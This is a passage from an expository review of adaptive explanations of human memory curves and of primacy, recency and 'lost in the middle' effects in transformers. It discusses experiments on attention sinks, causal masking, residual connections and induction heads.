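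Anderson, Tweney and colleagues (1997) tested that claim in *Need probability affects retention* by making need rise or fall with delay. (This is Richard Anderson, not the John Anderson of the original theory.) Twenty students each completed 85 trials. On every trial, a student read aloud three two-digit numbers to remember, then read out other numbers for 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds. The trial ended with either a recall test or the message "no test". For half the students, the chance of a test rose from 29% at the shortest delay to 100% at the longest, and for the other half it fell from 100% to 29%. Both groups had 55 tests, so they differed only in how the tests were spread across the delays.

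As predicted, the students whose tests came mostly after short delays forgot faster. The exponents of the two groups' forgetting curves differed by more than 0.079, the smallest difference that would have been significant. One of the fitted curves, 2.61 × *t*^(−0.52), falls from 2.6 numbers after one second to 0.6 after 16 seconds. With an exponent 0.079 closer to zero, it would fall only to about 0.8.

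In a second experiment, with 30 students, the chance of a test either fell with delay or stayed at 65%. Forgetting was again steeper when the chance fell, but only in the last two-fifths of the session, perhaps because students took longer to learn the weaker contrast. Most memory experiments test people equally often at every delay, so they may make forgetting look slower than it would be where need declines over time. That could be one reason, besides noise, why laboratory forgetting curves are flatter than the recurrence curves for headlines and email.

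How did the students do it? They recalled about equally well at the shortest delays and drew apart at longer ones, so Anderson and colleagues suspected silent rehearsal during the delay, although the students said they couldn't rehearse while reading out numbers. The schedule of tests makes this plausible. If a student could not tell in advance how long a trial would last, the chance that it would end in a test changed as the seconds passed:

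| Time passed without a test or message | Tests mostly after long delays | Tests mostly after short delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% |
| More than 1 second | 74% | 56% |
| More than 2 seconds | 82% | 47% |
| More than 4 seconds | 91% | 38% |
| More than 8 seconds | 100% | 29% |

At the start, both groups had the same reason to memorize the numbers. After eight seconds, one group could be certain of a test and the other could expect not to be tested. A sensible person in either group would make the same effort at first, then keep it up only if a test was likely, which would produce the pattern Anderson and colleagues found. They acknowledged that the groups might instead have memorized the numbers differently from the outset, but that recall after one second was too near the maximum of three for the difference to show.

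There were limits to the adaptation. The students whose tests came mostly after long delays needed the numbers more as time went on, but their recall still declined. A power function also remained the best description of forgetting in every condition, which Anderson and colleagues took to mean that need changes the slope of the curve but not its form. That conclusion is less secure, because they compared the candidate functions on data averaged over students, and averaging can itself create power curves. (Two of them published a paper on that very problem the same year.)

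### How a mechanism and an adaptation can both be true

The adaptive explanation could still hold if silent rehearsal produced the difference between the groups. The schedule would have led the students to rehearse as they did, and that rehearsal would have matched their memory to the schedule. Anderson and colleagues point out that the theory concerns the match between performance and environment, so it is compatible with many mechanisms, and a drifting context could be another of them.

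The adaptive explanation is hard to refute because it is compatible with many mechanisms, so it matters what kind of adaptation researchers mean. A person who rehearses more when a test is likely is using memory sensibly, but unrehearsed memories might still fade at a fixed rate. An experimenter could test this by repeating the 1997 study with a task that reliably prevents rehearsal, or with material that people don't know they will need. If the difference in slopes disappeared, the original result would be evidence of flexible strategy rather than of a memory system that adjusts itself to need. If forgetting were slower when need declined more steeply, that would count against both explanations.

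Some evidence counts against rapid tuning. Healey and Kahana analysed recall by people with extensive practice at recalling 16-word lists, a task in which every word is equally useful. Most still began with the last word, though one subgroup tended to start a few words earlier and another at the beginning of the list. Almost everyone showed a recognizable version of the usual serial position curve. If memory quickly adjusted to a task's demands, so much practice should have flattened the curve.

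Defenders of the adaptation account can reply in two ways. First, reporting the last words first, before they are forgotten, may be an efficient strategy even when all words count equally. Second, memory may be adapted to a lifetime of experience, or to the lives of distant ancestors, and an experiment is too short to change it. The second reply could explain away almost any failed prediction in the laboratory, so it is convincing only if researchers say beforehand how long the adaptation should take.

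## Language models trained from scratch on human memory tasks

An experimenter can fairly easily control everything a neural network has needed to remember, which is impossible with a person. Salvatore and colleagues used this control to test an adaptive explanation of the "lost in the middle" effect. They proposed that ordinary training text places two kinds of demand on a language model. Some tasks require information from anywhere in the input, and others mostly require the most recent information. On this account, the first demand leads to primacy, the second leads to recency, and a model trained on both recalls information from the middle less well.

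The three models had the same designs as GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B, which have about 124 million, 774 million and 1.2 billion weights. All three started from random weights and learned only from lists, so they had never processed ordinary text.

### Setting the demand

Each model trained on 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns and saw each list 25 times. In free recall, the model had to output all 64 words. The target answers were random shuffles of each list, to avoid teaching the model an order. In running span, it had to output only the last *n* words, with *n* from 1 to 7. In the combined task, it had to output the last *n* words and then the whole list.

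A running-span trial requires the *k*th word from the end whenever *n* is at least *k*. With *n* drawn evenly from 1 to 7, that happens in (8 − *k*)/7 of trials. The combined task adds this to the even demand of free recall:

| Word, counting from the end | Free recall | Running span | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2nd | 1 | .86 | 1.86 |
| 4th | 1 | .57 | 1.57 |
| 7th | 1 | .14 | 1.14 |
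| 8th to 64th | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of the three tasks requires the first word of the list more often than a word in the middle, so if a model recalls the first word better than the 32nd, demand alone can't be the reason.

### What the models learned

After training on free recall alone, all three models tended to recall words from the start of the list first, but not more accurately. After recalling a word, they also tended to recall the one that followed it in the list.

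After training on running span, the models were most likely to recall the last word and less likely to recall words further from the end. Salvatore and colleagues call this a recency effect, but a model with perfect memory would produce the same slope. It would report the last word on every trial and the seventh from the end on only 14% of trials, because the other 86% don't require it. To test for a recency effect in memory itself, the researchers would have to divide the number of recalls at each position by the number of trials that required that position, much as the conditional response probability divides by opportunities.

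The combined task is more informative because its curve covers the full recall, in which every word counts on every trial. Both GPT-2 models now recalled the first and last words better than the middle ones, producing a U-shaped curve. Llama still recalled almost everything, but it now started from either end of the list.

Language models don't usually recall lists, so Salvatore and colleagues repeated the experiment with a task closer to next-token prediction. The model received 64 single characters, then a short run of them followed by blanks, and had to fill in what came next. If the list contained "K 4 # T", for example, the prompt "K 4 _ _" required "# T". In one version, the prompts were drawn evenly from the whole list. In another, they came mostly from near the end, with extra weight on the last seven characters. In a third, each trial had one prompt of each kind. Accuracy reached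 its ceiling with either kind of prompt alone. With both, the two GPT-2 models had a pronounced U-shaped accuracy curve and Llama had a slight one.

### Reading in one direction

Since the demand doesn't favour the start of the list, Salvatore and colleagues suspected that primacy came partly from causal masking, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. They tested this by training two networks of other kinds on free recall.

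One model was a recurrent network, which reads a list one word at a time and updates a running state. It usually started recall with the first word and moved forward, and it recalled the early words almost perfectly. The other was T5, a transformer with an encoder that reads the list and a decoder that writes the output. The encoder has no causal mask, so it can use the words both before and after each word when processing it. T5 was about equally likely to start recall anywhere in the list, and its recall curve was flat. The researchers concluded that primacy requires both an even demand and processing in one direction.

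Two networks are weak evidence for that conclusion because they differ in more than the direction of reading. A recurrent network repeatedly updates a state of fixed size, while T5 keeps a separate record of every word. Like GPT-2, T5 also writes its answer one word at a time without access to later words, so the researchers' term for networks that show primacy, "autoregressive", describes part of T5 too. A cleaner experiment would remove GPT-2's mask over the list and change nothing else. If primacy disappeared, the direction of reading would be a much more convincing cause.

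### Attention sinks

Salvatore and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside the transformers. They suspected attention sinks, which are early tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. A researcher at MIT HAN Lab, who coined the name, attributes them to the requirement that attention weights add up to one. An attention unit must assign all of its weight even when no token is relevant, and the first token is a convenient place for it because it is available from every position.

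To identify sinks, the researchers averaged the attention that the first token received from itself and every later token. Suppose an input has five tokens, which give the first one .75 to 1.00 of their attention:

(1.00 + .90 + .80 + .85 + .75) ÷ 5 = .86

The researchers used a threshold of .80, so this unit would count as having a sink. They then used dropout, which sets some of a network's values to zero, to disrupt whole attention layers that contained such units.

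The disruption had no significant effect on running span. In free recall, it lowered accuracy throughout the list, most at the beginning. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve and recalled less of the whole list, while Llama lost accuracy only near the beginning. Results were similar in the character task, where disruption made no difference when the prompts came mostly from the end, impaired the GPT-2 models when they came evenly from the whole list, and reduced performance when each trial had both kinds of prompt. The paper reports a loss in free recall for every model in one place but a negligible effect on Llama in another.

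The models could still do the running span task after the disruption, so it had not simply broken them. But running span is much easier than free recall. It requires recalling an average of four words, all from the last seven positions, instead of 64, so performance might survive many kinds of damage that would ruin free recall. Disrupting a whole layer also affects everything else the layer does, so the experiment needs a comparison with equally severe damage to layers without sinks.

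In a further test with GPT-2 Small, disrupting attention at the first token reduced recall of the entire list, whereas disrupting it at another position reduced recall only of the word there and its neighbours. This is good evidence that the first token has a special role, but that role seems to be in recall generally rather than in primacy specifically. In these inputs, the first token marks the start of the list, so it isn't simply a record of the first word.

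Sinks may not be necessary for a weak middle. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj et al., 2026) tested transformers and state-space models, which carry a running state instead of using attention, and found that retrieval was weakest for material in the middle of the prompt. Another way to test the role of sinks, without damaging a trained network, would be to train models that don't need them. A few recent designs, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, let an attention unit leave some of its weight unassigned. If such a model still began recall at the start of the list, sinks would not be the main cause of primacy.

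### Is the U-shape an optimal adaptation?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the U-shape is "an optimal adaptation" to mixed demands, given the constraints of the models' architecture. But demand in the combined task is flat for the first 57 words and rises over the last seven, so adapting to it alone would produce a flat curve with a rise at the end. Demand therefore mainly explains recency. The researchers accept that it doesn't fully explain primacy, so they also consider causal masking and attention sinks.

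Even the recency effect has another possible explanation. In the combined task, the model outputs the last *n* words just before it recalls the whole list. If it gives both answers in one continuous output, it could copy the late words from its first answer, much as Rundus's students recalled nearly all the words they had just rehearsed. Before full recall began, the last word of the list would have appeared twice on every trial, and the seventh from the end twice on one trial in seven. Reversing the order of the two answers would show how much of the recency effect comes from this repetition.

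In the character task, combining an even demand with one weighted towards the end gives a demand weighted more mildly towards the end. Accuracy was at its ceiling under both original demands, so there is no obvious reason for the intermediate one to produce a U-shaped accuracy curve. Perhaps having two prompts in each trial made the task harder, and the architecture determined where the errors fell. Researchers could check this by giving one prompt per trial, drawn from each distribution half the time.

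The GPT-2 models' results also look less than optimal. These models recalled nearly all 64 words when free recall was their only task, and the combined task added an average of only four words. The optimum was presumably still near-perfect recall, which Llama achieved. Salvatore and colleagues reply that a model's architecture and size affect how it responds to the demand, and they cite earlier findings that more complex models have less trouble with material in the middle.

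Calling the U-shape optimal under constraints requires identifying the constraint. Causal masking can't be enough, because Llama has it too. Model size could be the constraint, but GPT-2 Large has about six times as many weights as GPT-2 Small and still had the U-shape. Llama has only 1.6 times as many weights as GPT-2 Large, and it differs in other ways, including how it represents position. If training the GPT-2 models for longer removed the dip in the middle, the dip was probably a sign of unfinished learning. If the dip remained, a real limit would be more plausible.

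The preference for starting at the beginning is even harder to describe as optimal, because the target answers were in random order. If the models learned in the usual way, their penalty was minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next token. Each word on the list is equally likely to come first in the target answer, so the best prediction under this penalty gives each a probability of 1/64, for an average penalty of ln 64, or 4.159. Doubling the probability of the list's first word and lowering the others slightly raises the average penalty to 4.164.

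Training therefore discourages a preference for any one starting word, but only very weakly, so a slight preference that came from the architecture could easily survive. If the model always outputs the most probable token, that preference would make it begin with the first word of the list every time. In the human policy that Zhang and colleagues derived, by contrast, starting at the beginning increases the number of words recalled.

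The argument is weakest for real language models, because Salvatore and colleagues did not measure how often ordinary training text requires information from each distance. They argue that getting the effects from simple lists makes it more likely that optimization causes them, rather than a peculiarity of a dataset. They acknowledge that other mixtures of tasks might produce the same curve. Their experiments show that mixed training can produce a U-shaped curve in some models, but not that it causes commercial models to neglect the middle of their input.

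The combined task may also be a poor imitation of text. It places 16% of the demand on the last seven words and 10% on the first seven, whereas a demand that followed Barenholtz's 1/distance law over 64 positions would place 55% on the last seven and 2% on the first seven. Training models on that demand would be a more realistic test. The U-shape may not require training, however. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that it follows from the architecture and is present before training.

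### Networks that find their own order

Reinforcement learning is a better way to find out whether one order of recall works better than another, because the network produces its own answers, is rewarded for good ones and can discover a useful order without seeing examples. Salvatore and Zhang trained their recurrent network with attention this way. It earned 1 point for each correct word and lost 1 for each wrong word and half a point for each repetition. It also had to decide when to stop. The highest possible score was 14, and training gave later words only slightly less weight than earlier ones.

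After 50,000 training rounds of four lists each, the network almost always started with the first word and continued forwards. Zhang and colleagues had derived the same policy from CMR, although their analysis had no penalty for errors. Salvatore and Zhang had already shown that the network's design corresponds closely to CMR, so the network and CMR are not independent. But the network's behaviour is better evidence than the GPT-2 results that the policy is useful, because the network could try other orders and keep any that earned more reward.

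Early in training, the network behaved more like an average person. It recalled the last words best and often moved backwards through the list. Both tendencies faded as its scores improved. The network begins recall in the state it was in at the end of the list, so the last words are the easiest to reach, and it has to learn to get back to the first. This supports the idea that recency is an obstacle in free recall. It also shows that a recency effect can be a sign of incomplete training, which is one reason to ask whether the GPT-2 models had finished learning. People don't seem to follow the same course, since most of the practised participants studied by Healey and Kahana still began with the last word.

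How the network returned to the first word depended on the size of its running state. With a state of 32 numbers, it learned to direct its attention to the beginning of the list. With 128 numbers, its attention stayed on the last word at the start of recall, yet it recalled the first word first. Salvatore and Zhang infer that the larger network kept the beginning of the list in its running state.

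They checked this by training networks without attention. The smallest recalled almost nothing, and those with 64 numbers recalled less than networks with attention. With 128 numbers, attention made no reliable difference (*p* = .88). The researchers compare the smaller networks without attention to ten people with amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobe, who recalled fewer words than healthy people and made fewer backward steps. On this comparison, retrieving an earlier context matters most when working memory is too small to hold what the person needs.

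Other networks learn more varied strategies. Li, Jensen and colleagues, in *A neural network model of free recall learns multiple memory strategies* (2026), trained recurrent networks that could store and retrieve their own past states. Some learned to use a gradually changing context to recall words forwards, as in CMR, and others used a similar context to recall them backwards. The best-performing networks used an index code, an internal representation of each word's position that did not depend on the word itself. They recalled a list by going through the positions in order, which the researchers compare to walking through a memory palace.

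Two conditions made the index code more likely. The first was a reward for recalling the whole list and not just a few words. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor controls how much later rewards count. At 0.9, the tenth word recalled counts 0.9⁹, or 39%, as much as the first, which favors starting with whatever is easiest to recall. At 1, every word counts equally, which favors recalling the whole list even if the strategy starts slowly. The second condition was that the network couldn't rely on recency, because the researchers erased much of its running state between study and recall. This is similar to giving a person a distracting task.

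The networks' strategy depends on the available cues as well as the rewards. Li and colleagues added an outside signal that drifted slowly during each list, as light or background noise might. They trained 20 networks at each of four signal strengths, including zero. With stronger signals, fewer networks learned an index code and more relied on context. But when exactly the same sequence of signals accompanied every list, the index code became very common. A signal that is always the same at the fifth word can mark that position, like a room in a familiar house. When the words had related meanings, the networks recalled similar words together and were less likely to use the index code, so there may be no single best order once words have meaning.

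These findings complicate the comparison between people and language models. In CMR, forward recall is best because a recalled word is a reliable cue to the next word but not to the previous one. GPT-2 and Llama receive information about position along with each word, so they could in principle learn a position code and recall a list in either direction. Their forward recall looks like the optimal policy but may have a different cause. Li and colleagues note that strongly forward recall can come from either a context code or a position code, so behaviour alone doesn't identify the strategy.

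Li and colleagues examined free recall by 200 young adults and found individuals who resembled each of the three strategies, though they hand-picked the four people shown as examples of each. A small group recalled mostly forwards without being told to. Across all 200, a stronger forward preference was again associated with better recall. *A neural network model trained on free recall* reports a related result for networks, in which a stronger tendency to recall neighbouring words together predicted better performance.

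An index code works best when there is only one list to remember. Li and colleagues cleared their networks' memory after every trial, so the fifth word of one list never interfered with the fifth word of another. People's memory isn't cleared between lists, so if they stored every list by position alone, words in the same position on different lists would interfere with one another. They would need some record of context to tell today's list from yesterday's.

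## What inside a network produces primacy and recency

If an untrained language model's output already depends less on the middle of its input than on the ends, that pattern can't have begun as an adaptation to training text. Several theorists have therefore calculated how much a transformer's architecture alone allows each input token to affect the output.

### How causal masking favours early tokens

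A transformer stacks attention units in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this stacking turns causal masking into a bias towards early tokens. In the first layer, a token draws on the raw tokens up to its own position. In the second, those tokens already contain information from the tokens before them. Information from the first token can therefore reach the last one directly or through any token in between, while information from later tokens has fewer routes.

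Four tokens are enough to show this. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the fourth token is a mixture of a quarter of each, so there is no bias yet. In the second layer, it takes a quarter of what each token now contains. The first token makes up all of itself, half of the second token, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share is

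¼ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 25/48

The same sum gives 13/48 for the second token, 7/48 for the third and 3/48 for the fourth. More than half of the last token's content now comes from the first token, and 6% comes from the last token itself.

Wu and colleagues proved that in a network made only of attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text. Attention weights can become very small but never exactly zero, so each token always keeps some influence on the later tokens that can attend to it. Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it. If every token can attend to an opening block, influence converges on the block as a whole.

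Earlier experiments had found attention sinks in the same places, on the first token of a windowed network and throughout the opening block of the other kind. But a token can accumulate influence without being a sink. With uniform attention over 2,048 tokens, the first token receives an average of only 0.4% of each token's attention, far below the 80% that Salvatore and colleagues required for a sink. Chowdhury argues that the architecture forces sinks on a network before it learns to use them, but the architecture forces only a large total influence. The network still has to learn to concentrate attention on one token within a layer.

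### How residual connections bring back the end

Real transformers don't depend on their first token alone. One reason is that they have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so every token keeps a copy of itself. In the four-token example, suppose each layer averages the attention result with that copy. Over two layers, a quarter of the last token's content is copied twice, half passes through attention once, and a quarter passes through attention twice. The first token's share becomes

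¼ × 0 + ½ × ¼ + ¼ × 25/48 = 49/192

| Source of the last token's content | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 25/48 (.52) | 13/48 (.27) | 7/48 (.15) | 3/48 (.06) |
| Attention averaged with a copy | 49/192 (.26) | 37/192 (.19) | 31/192 (.16) | 75/192 (.39) |

The second row is U-shaped, although the network has learned nothing and the tokens have no meaning.

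Chowdhury derived the equivalent formula for any number of tokens and layers. If *x* is a token's place in the input, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, then information that has passed through attention *r* times has a density of

(ln(1/*x*))^(*r* − 1) ÷ (*r* − 1)!

For *r* = 1 this is flat. For *r* = 2 it falls from 2.3 at one-tenth of the way through the input to 0.7 at halfway and 0.1 at nine-tenths. Higher values of *r* concentrate it further towards the start. The copied part adds a separate spike at the last token. If attention supplies a share α of each layer's output and there are *H* layers, the size of the spike is (1 − α)^*H*.

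That expression makes the U-shape sensitive to depth. Extending the four-token example to eight layers gives these shares:

| Attention's share of each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | .79 | .14 | .05 | .02 |
| One tenth | .20 | .14 | .12 | .54 |

With equal averaging, the U-shape present after two layers is gone by the eighth. It survives only if the changes each layer makes to the tokens are small. Residual connections alone therefore don't guarantee recency in a deep network, and the theory needs a realistic value for attention's share.

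Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured that share in trained models. They compared the size of the tokens' internal states before and after each layer with the size of the change that attention made. If a state of size 10 receives an update of size 2 at right angles to it, the new size is 10.2, and their formula gives attention a share of

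(10.2 + 2 − 10) ÷ (2 × 10.2) = 11%

They then used the measured shares to predict how much each token influences the model's next prediction, and compared the results with the effect of slightly changing each token in turn. They tested ten models with 3 to 176 billion weights, mainly on passages of 256 tokens. They defined the error as the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error was 62% of the passage's length for attention alone, 60% for equal averaging and 9% for the measured shares. When they strengthened or weakened the attention updates in six models, the theory correctly predicted whether primacy and recency would increase or decrease in all 24 comparisons.

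The third influence they identified is how a model represents position. Some models use ALiBi, which favours recent tokens by lowering attention scores in proportion to distance. For a network without residual connections, Wu and colleagues calculated that influence peaks about *t* ÷ (e^*m* − 1) tokens back, where *t* is the number of layers and *m* is the penalty per token. With 24 layers, the peak is 228 tokens back at a penalty of 0.1 and 14 back at a penalty of 1. The peak moves towards the start with more layers and towards the end with a steeper penalty. Because influence has only one peak, masking and a distance penalty don't produce a U-shape by themselves.

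Most recent models instead use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. Chowdhury found that removing it from an untrained network barely changed the influence curve (rank correlation .99). The vectors initially point in random directions, so rotating them has no systematic effect. Rotary encoding may still have an effect after training, when the vectors are no longer random. Wu and colleagues found that it reduced the early bias in small trained networks, though by less than a distance penalty did.

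### What training does to the initial bias

Chowdhury compared untrained and pretrained versions of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on 200 passages of 2,048 tokens. Before training, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one. Training strengthened this bias, raising the ratio to about 1,000.

Training also changed the curve's shape. Before training, the late advantage was limited to the final token, but in the trained model it covered the last 10–15% of the input, or roughly 200 to 300 tokens. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model's curve had sharp spikes at the joins. In a separate run from random weights, similar spikes appeared within about 50 training steps, while the middle weakened relative to the end.

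A recency effect in retrieval requires the broader late advantage, which training produces. The final token of a prompt is often the end of a question, so extra influence for that token alone would not help a model find a fact stated a page earlier. Demand could plausibly explain the broader advantage, since Barenholtz found that nearby text helps prediction most. He found almost no special value in opening sentences, so adaptation explains less about primacy, and the architecture already creates a bias toward early text.

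Chowdhury gives a different reason why the dip persists. The signals that adjust a network's weights follow the same routes as its information, so tokens in the middle have less effect on learning. This may slow the dip's correction, but comparing one model before and after training can't show whether the dip persisted because these signals were weak or because it helped the model predict the training text.

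Wu and colleagues come closer to separating these explanations because they controlled where the useful information was. They trained small attention networks on sequences of eight labelled items, each followed by a query that matched one of the items, and the network had to give that item's label. The test items came from categories absent from training, so the network could not rely on memorized labels.

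When the answer was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks favoured early items, more strongly with more layers, but did not show a U-shape. A U-shape appeared when training put the answer first on half the trials and last on the other half, provided the network had position codes. Without them, the causal mask let networks learn to favour the first position but not the last. The researchers also tried other positional biases in the training data, but none produced a U-shape.

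These results support the idea that retrieval demand shapes a network's recall, but they differ from those of Salvatore and colleagues, whose GPT-2 models developed a U-shape when demand favoured only the end. The tasks and networks differ too much to say why. Both studies show that an initial bias need not determine final accuracy. For example, the GPT-2 models had causal masks and residual connections, yet their accuracy had no dip after training on free recall alone.

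Attention can overcome a large difference in influence because its weights grow exponentially with its scores. Within one layer, a token's weight relative to the others grows 100-fold if its relative score rises by 4.6, and 1,000-fold if it rises by 6.9. A network that learns to recognize the relevant token can therefore compensate for a weak position, so a curve of average influence doesn't predict how often a model will retrieve a fact from the middle. Chowdhury doesn't claim to have measured retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval accuracy for future work.

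Chowdhury also disputes how much the other theory explains without training, calling it partly circular because it takes attention's share from trained models. Herasimchyk and colleagues did not estimate that share from the measured influence curves, and for the ALiBi models they also removed the text's content from the calculation. Their success shows that a few architectural quantities can describe a trained model's average bias. But if training sets one of those quantities, the bias could still be partly an adaptation. Researchers could test this by training identical networks on texts with different retrieval demands and checking whether attention's share changes.

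### Induction heads and the CMR model

Average influence also reveals little about how a model moves from one remembered item to the next. Models do this partly through induction heads, attention units that find an earlier match to the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. If the input contains "light cat table water" and later "cat", an induction head makes "table" more likely to come next.

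In 2024, *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* compared these heads with CMR, the model of human recall in which a drifting context links the words. The closest match is a circuit with two attention units:

| Step | Induction circuit | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first unit finds the earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position | A recalled word brings back the context linked to it |
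| 2 | The second unit uses that position to find the next token | The updated context gives support to studied words |
| 3 | That token becomes more likely in the output | A word with more support is more likely to come next |

Both systems go from an item to its place in the sequence and from there to another item, but they represent that place differently. CMR updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer can give all its tokens their positions at once. The circuit's forward steps come from a learned shift of one place, whereas CMR's come from a word's pre-experimental context. Transformers also have another kind of induction circuit, which resembles CMR less. Its first unit labels each token with the one before it, and its second unit searches those labels.

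The researchers gave twelve models sequences of random tokens repeated twice. For each attention head, they measured how its scores depended on distance from the earlier copy of the current token, then fitted the resulting curve with CMR and with a bell curve that had the same number of free parameters. Among the 20 strongest induction heads, the average error was 0.11 for CMR and 1.0 for the bell curve. Among the top 200, the average errors were 0.12 and 0.97.

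The difference is large, but a bell curve is a weak baseline because it falls equally fast on both sides of its peak. CMR also fitted some heads that attend to the earlier copy of a token instead of the token after it. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a head is an induction head, and it may partly reflect CMR's flexibility. Comparing CMR with a simple spike at the token after the earlier copy would be a harder test.

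In the Pythia models, whose developers had saved copies throughout training, the fitted drift rates rose early, while the models were rapidly getting better at predicting the repeated tokens. The final rates were high but below 1, which the researchers relate to Zhang and colleagues' result that incomplete drift helps when encoding or retrieval is noisy. The models resemble people only partly, since the heads' drift rates were higher for retrieval than for encoding, whereas the rates fitted to Zhang and colleagues' students were higher during study.

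The researchers then removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best and tested the models on ordinary web text. They measured how much better the models predicted the 500th token than the 50th, which indicates how much the models gain from a longer context. In most models, this gain shrank more than it did when the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The heads that CMR fitted best therefore seem to help models use context, but the reason may be unrelated to their likeness to CMR. Other heads can also compensate for the removed ones, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

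### How the heads change during training

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from random weights and examined their attention during training. They counted an attention head as an induction head if, among nearby tokens, its score was highest for the token after an earlier copy of the current one. When the smaller model was trained on Wikipedia articles, it went from 4 induction heads to 20 over 4,000 steps, and their average induction score rose from .0007 to .0024. Training on larger web-text datasets gave final scores of .016 with one billion tokens and .05 with ten billion.

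The heads learned recency during training, as their recency slope, which measures how strongly they favour later tokens, rose from zero before training to .0029 at the end. This is compatible with Chowdhury's finding of recency in untrained networks, because that recency comes from residual copies of the last token, whereas Mistry and colleagues measured attention.

It might seem natural to conclude that the heads had adapted to the text, but another part of the experiment complicates this. Mistry and colleagues trained five versions of the smaller model that differed only in the strength of the position signal:

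| Strength of position signal | Average recency slope | Average induction score | Induction heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .0010 | 6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | .0034 | .0006 | 25 | 19.8 |
| 1 | .0029 | .0024 | 20 | 19.8 |
| 1.5 | .0045 | .0038 | 15 | 19.7 |
| 2 | .0053 | .0055 | 13 | 19.8 |

The recency slope varied from nothing to .0053, yet all five models predicted text about equally well. If one slope were the best adaptation to Wikipedia, models with other slopes should have predicted it less well. Either the exact slope of these heads matters little, or other parts of the network compensated. In both cases, finding recency in a set of heads is weak evidence that the training text required that amount of it.

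The heads' attention also covered a narrower range of context than human recall does. Their scores usually faded within two to four tokens after the match, with no similar gradual decline before it. People tend to recall neighbouring items together over a wide range of timescales.

To test the effect on the models' output, Mistry and colleagues gave them 500 tokens in random order, then repeated the middle one. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token that had followed it the first time rose about tenfold. Removing the strongest induction heads, around 5% of all heads, eliminated this preference. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had much less effect.

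### Is the output like human recall?

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on larger models, averaging over 5,000 random orders of 500 common words so that the words' meanings would cancel out. These are the probabilities that four models without chat training gave to the word after the earlier copy:

| Model | Intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 other heads removed |
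|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.1% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

The effect is small in absolute terms except in Gemma. Guessing evenly among the 500 words would give each a probability of 0.2%, more than the other three intact models gave the following word. Qwen still showed a clear peak at that word because it gave other words on the list even less. Llama's peak was slight, and Mistral's was on the repeated word itself, though chat training moved it to the following word. Removing other heads usually strengthened the preference for the following word, perhaps because some of them normally counteract the induction heads. In Gemma, removing either the induction heads or other heads destroyed most of the effect, so its result is less specific to induction heads than the other models'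 results.

Induction heads mattered more when the task called for ordered recall. Bajaj and colleagues showed models nine examples of a 14-letter list followed by an exact copy, then a tenth list to reproduce. The chat versions of Llama and Qwen moved to the correct next letter with probabilities of .98 and .97. Removing 50 induction heads lowered these to .28 and 0, while removing 50 other heads gave .90 and 1.00. But removing 100 other heads also reduced Qwen's probability to 0, so removals that large can break a model whichever heads they include.

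In the 500-word test, the models' preference was concentrated on the next word, whereas people also favour other nearby words. This can be consistent with the good fit of CMR to the models' attention heads, because the 2024 comparison fitted raw attention scores, before the network converts them into weights. Suppose a head gives scores of 6 to the next token, 3 to the one after and 2 to the previous one. The scores decline fairly gradually, but the weights among these three are .94, .05 and .02. A head can therefore have a human-like score curve and still promote almost nothing but the next word. Judging by their output, these models are closer to serial recall than to human free recall.

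### Primacy and recency without attention

State-space models offer a check on explanations that depend on attention, because they rely on a running state instead. For each part of that state, the update has roughly the form

new state = *a* × old state + *b* × current input

where *a* controls how much the model retains. In Mamba, a widely used design, the settings change with the input, so the model can forget quickly after one token and slowly after another.

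*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj et al.) compared four transformers with Mamba, Falcon-Mamba and Recurrent-Gemma. The first test repeated one token many times among random ones, then measured how strongly each model predicted the tokens that had followed it earlier. All seven models predicted these successors more strongly than other tokens, but they differed in which successors they favoured most. Mistral favoured late successors, Falcon-Mamba early ones, and Recurrent-Gemma both. Gemma's preference moved from the middle successors to the last ones as repetitions increased. No pattern consistently separated the transformers from the other models.

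In a second test, the models read five short episodes separated by 200 random tokens and then received a cue to one. According to the paper's summary, retrieval was weakest for episodes in the middle, but the detailed results make it less certain that the models shared this weakness. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Recurrent-Gemma generally retrieved late episodes best. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba were less reliable, especially for episodes near the end.

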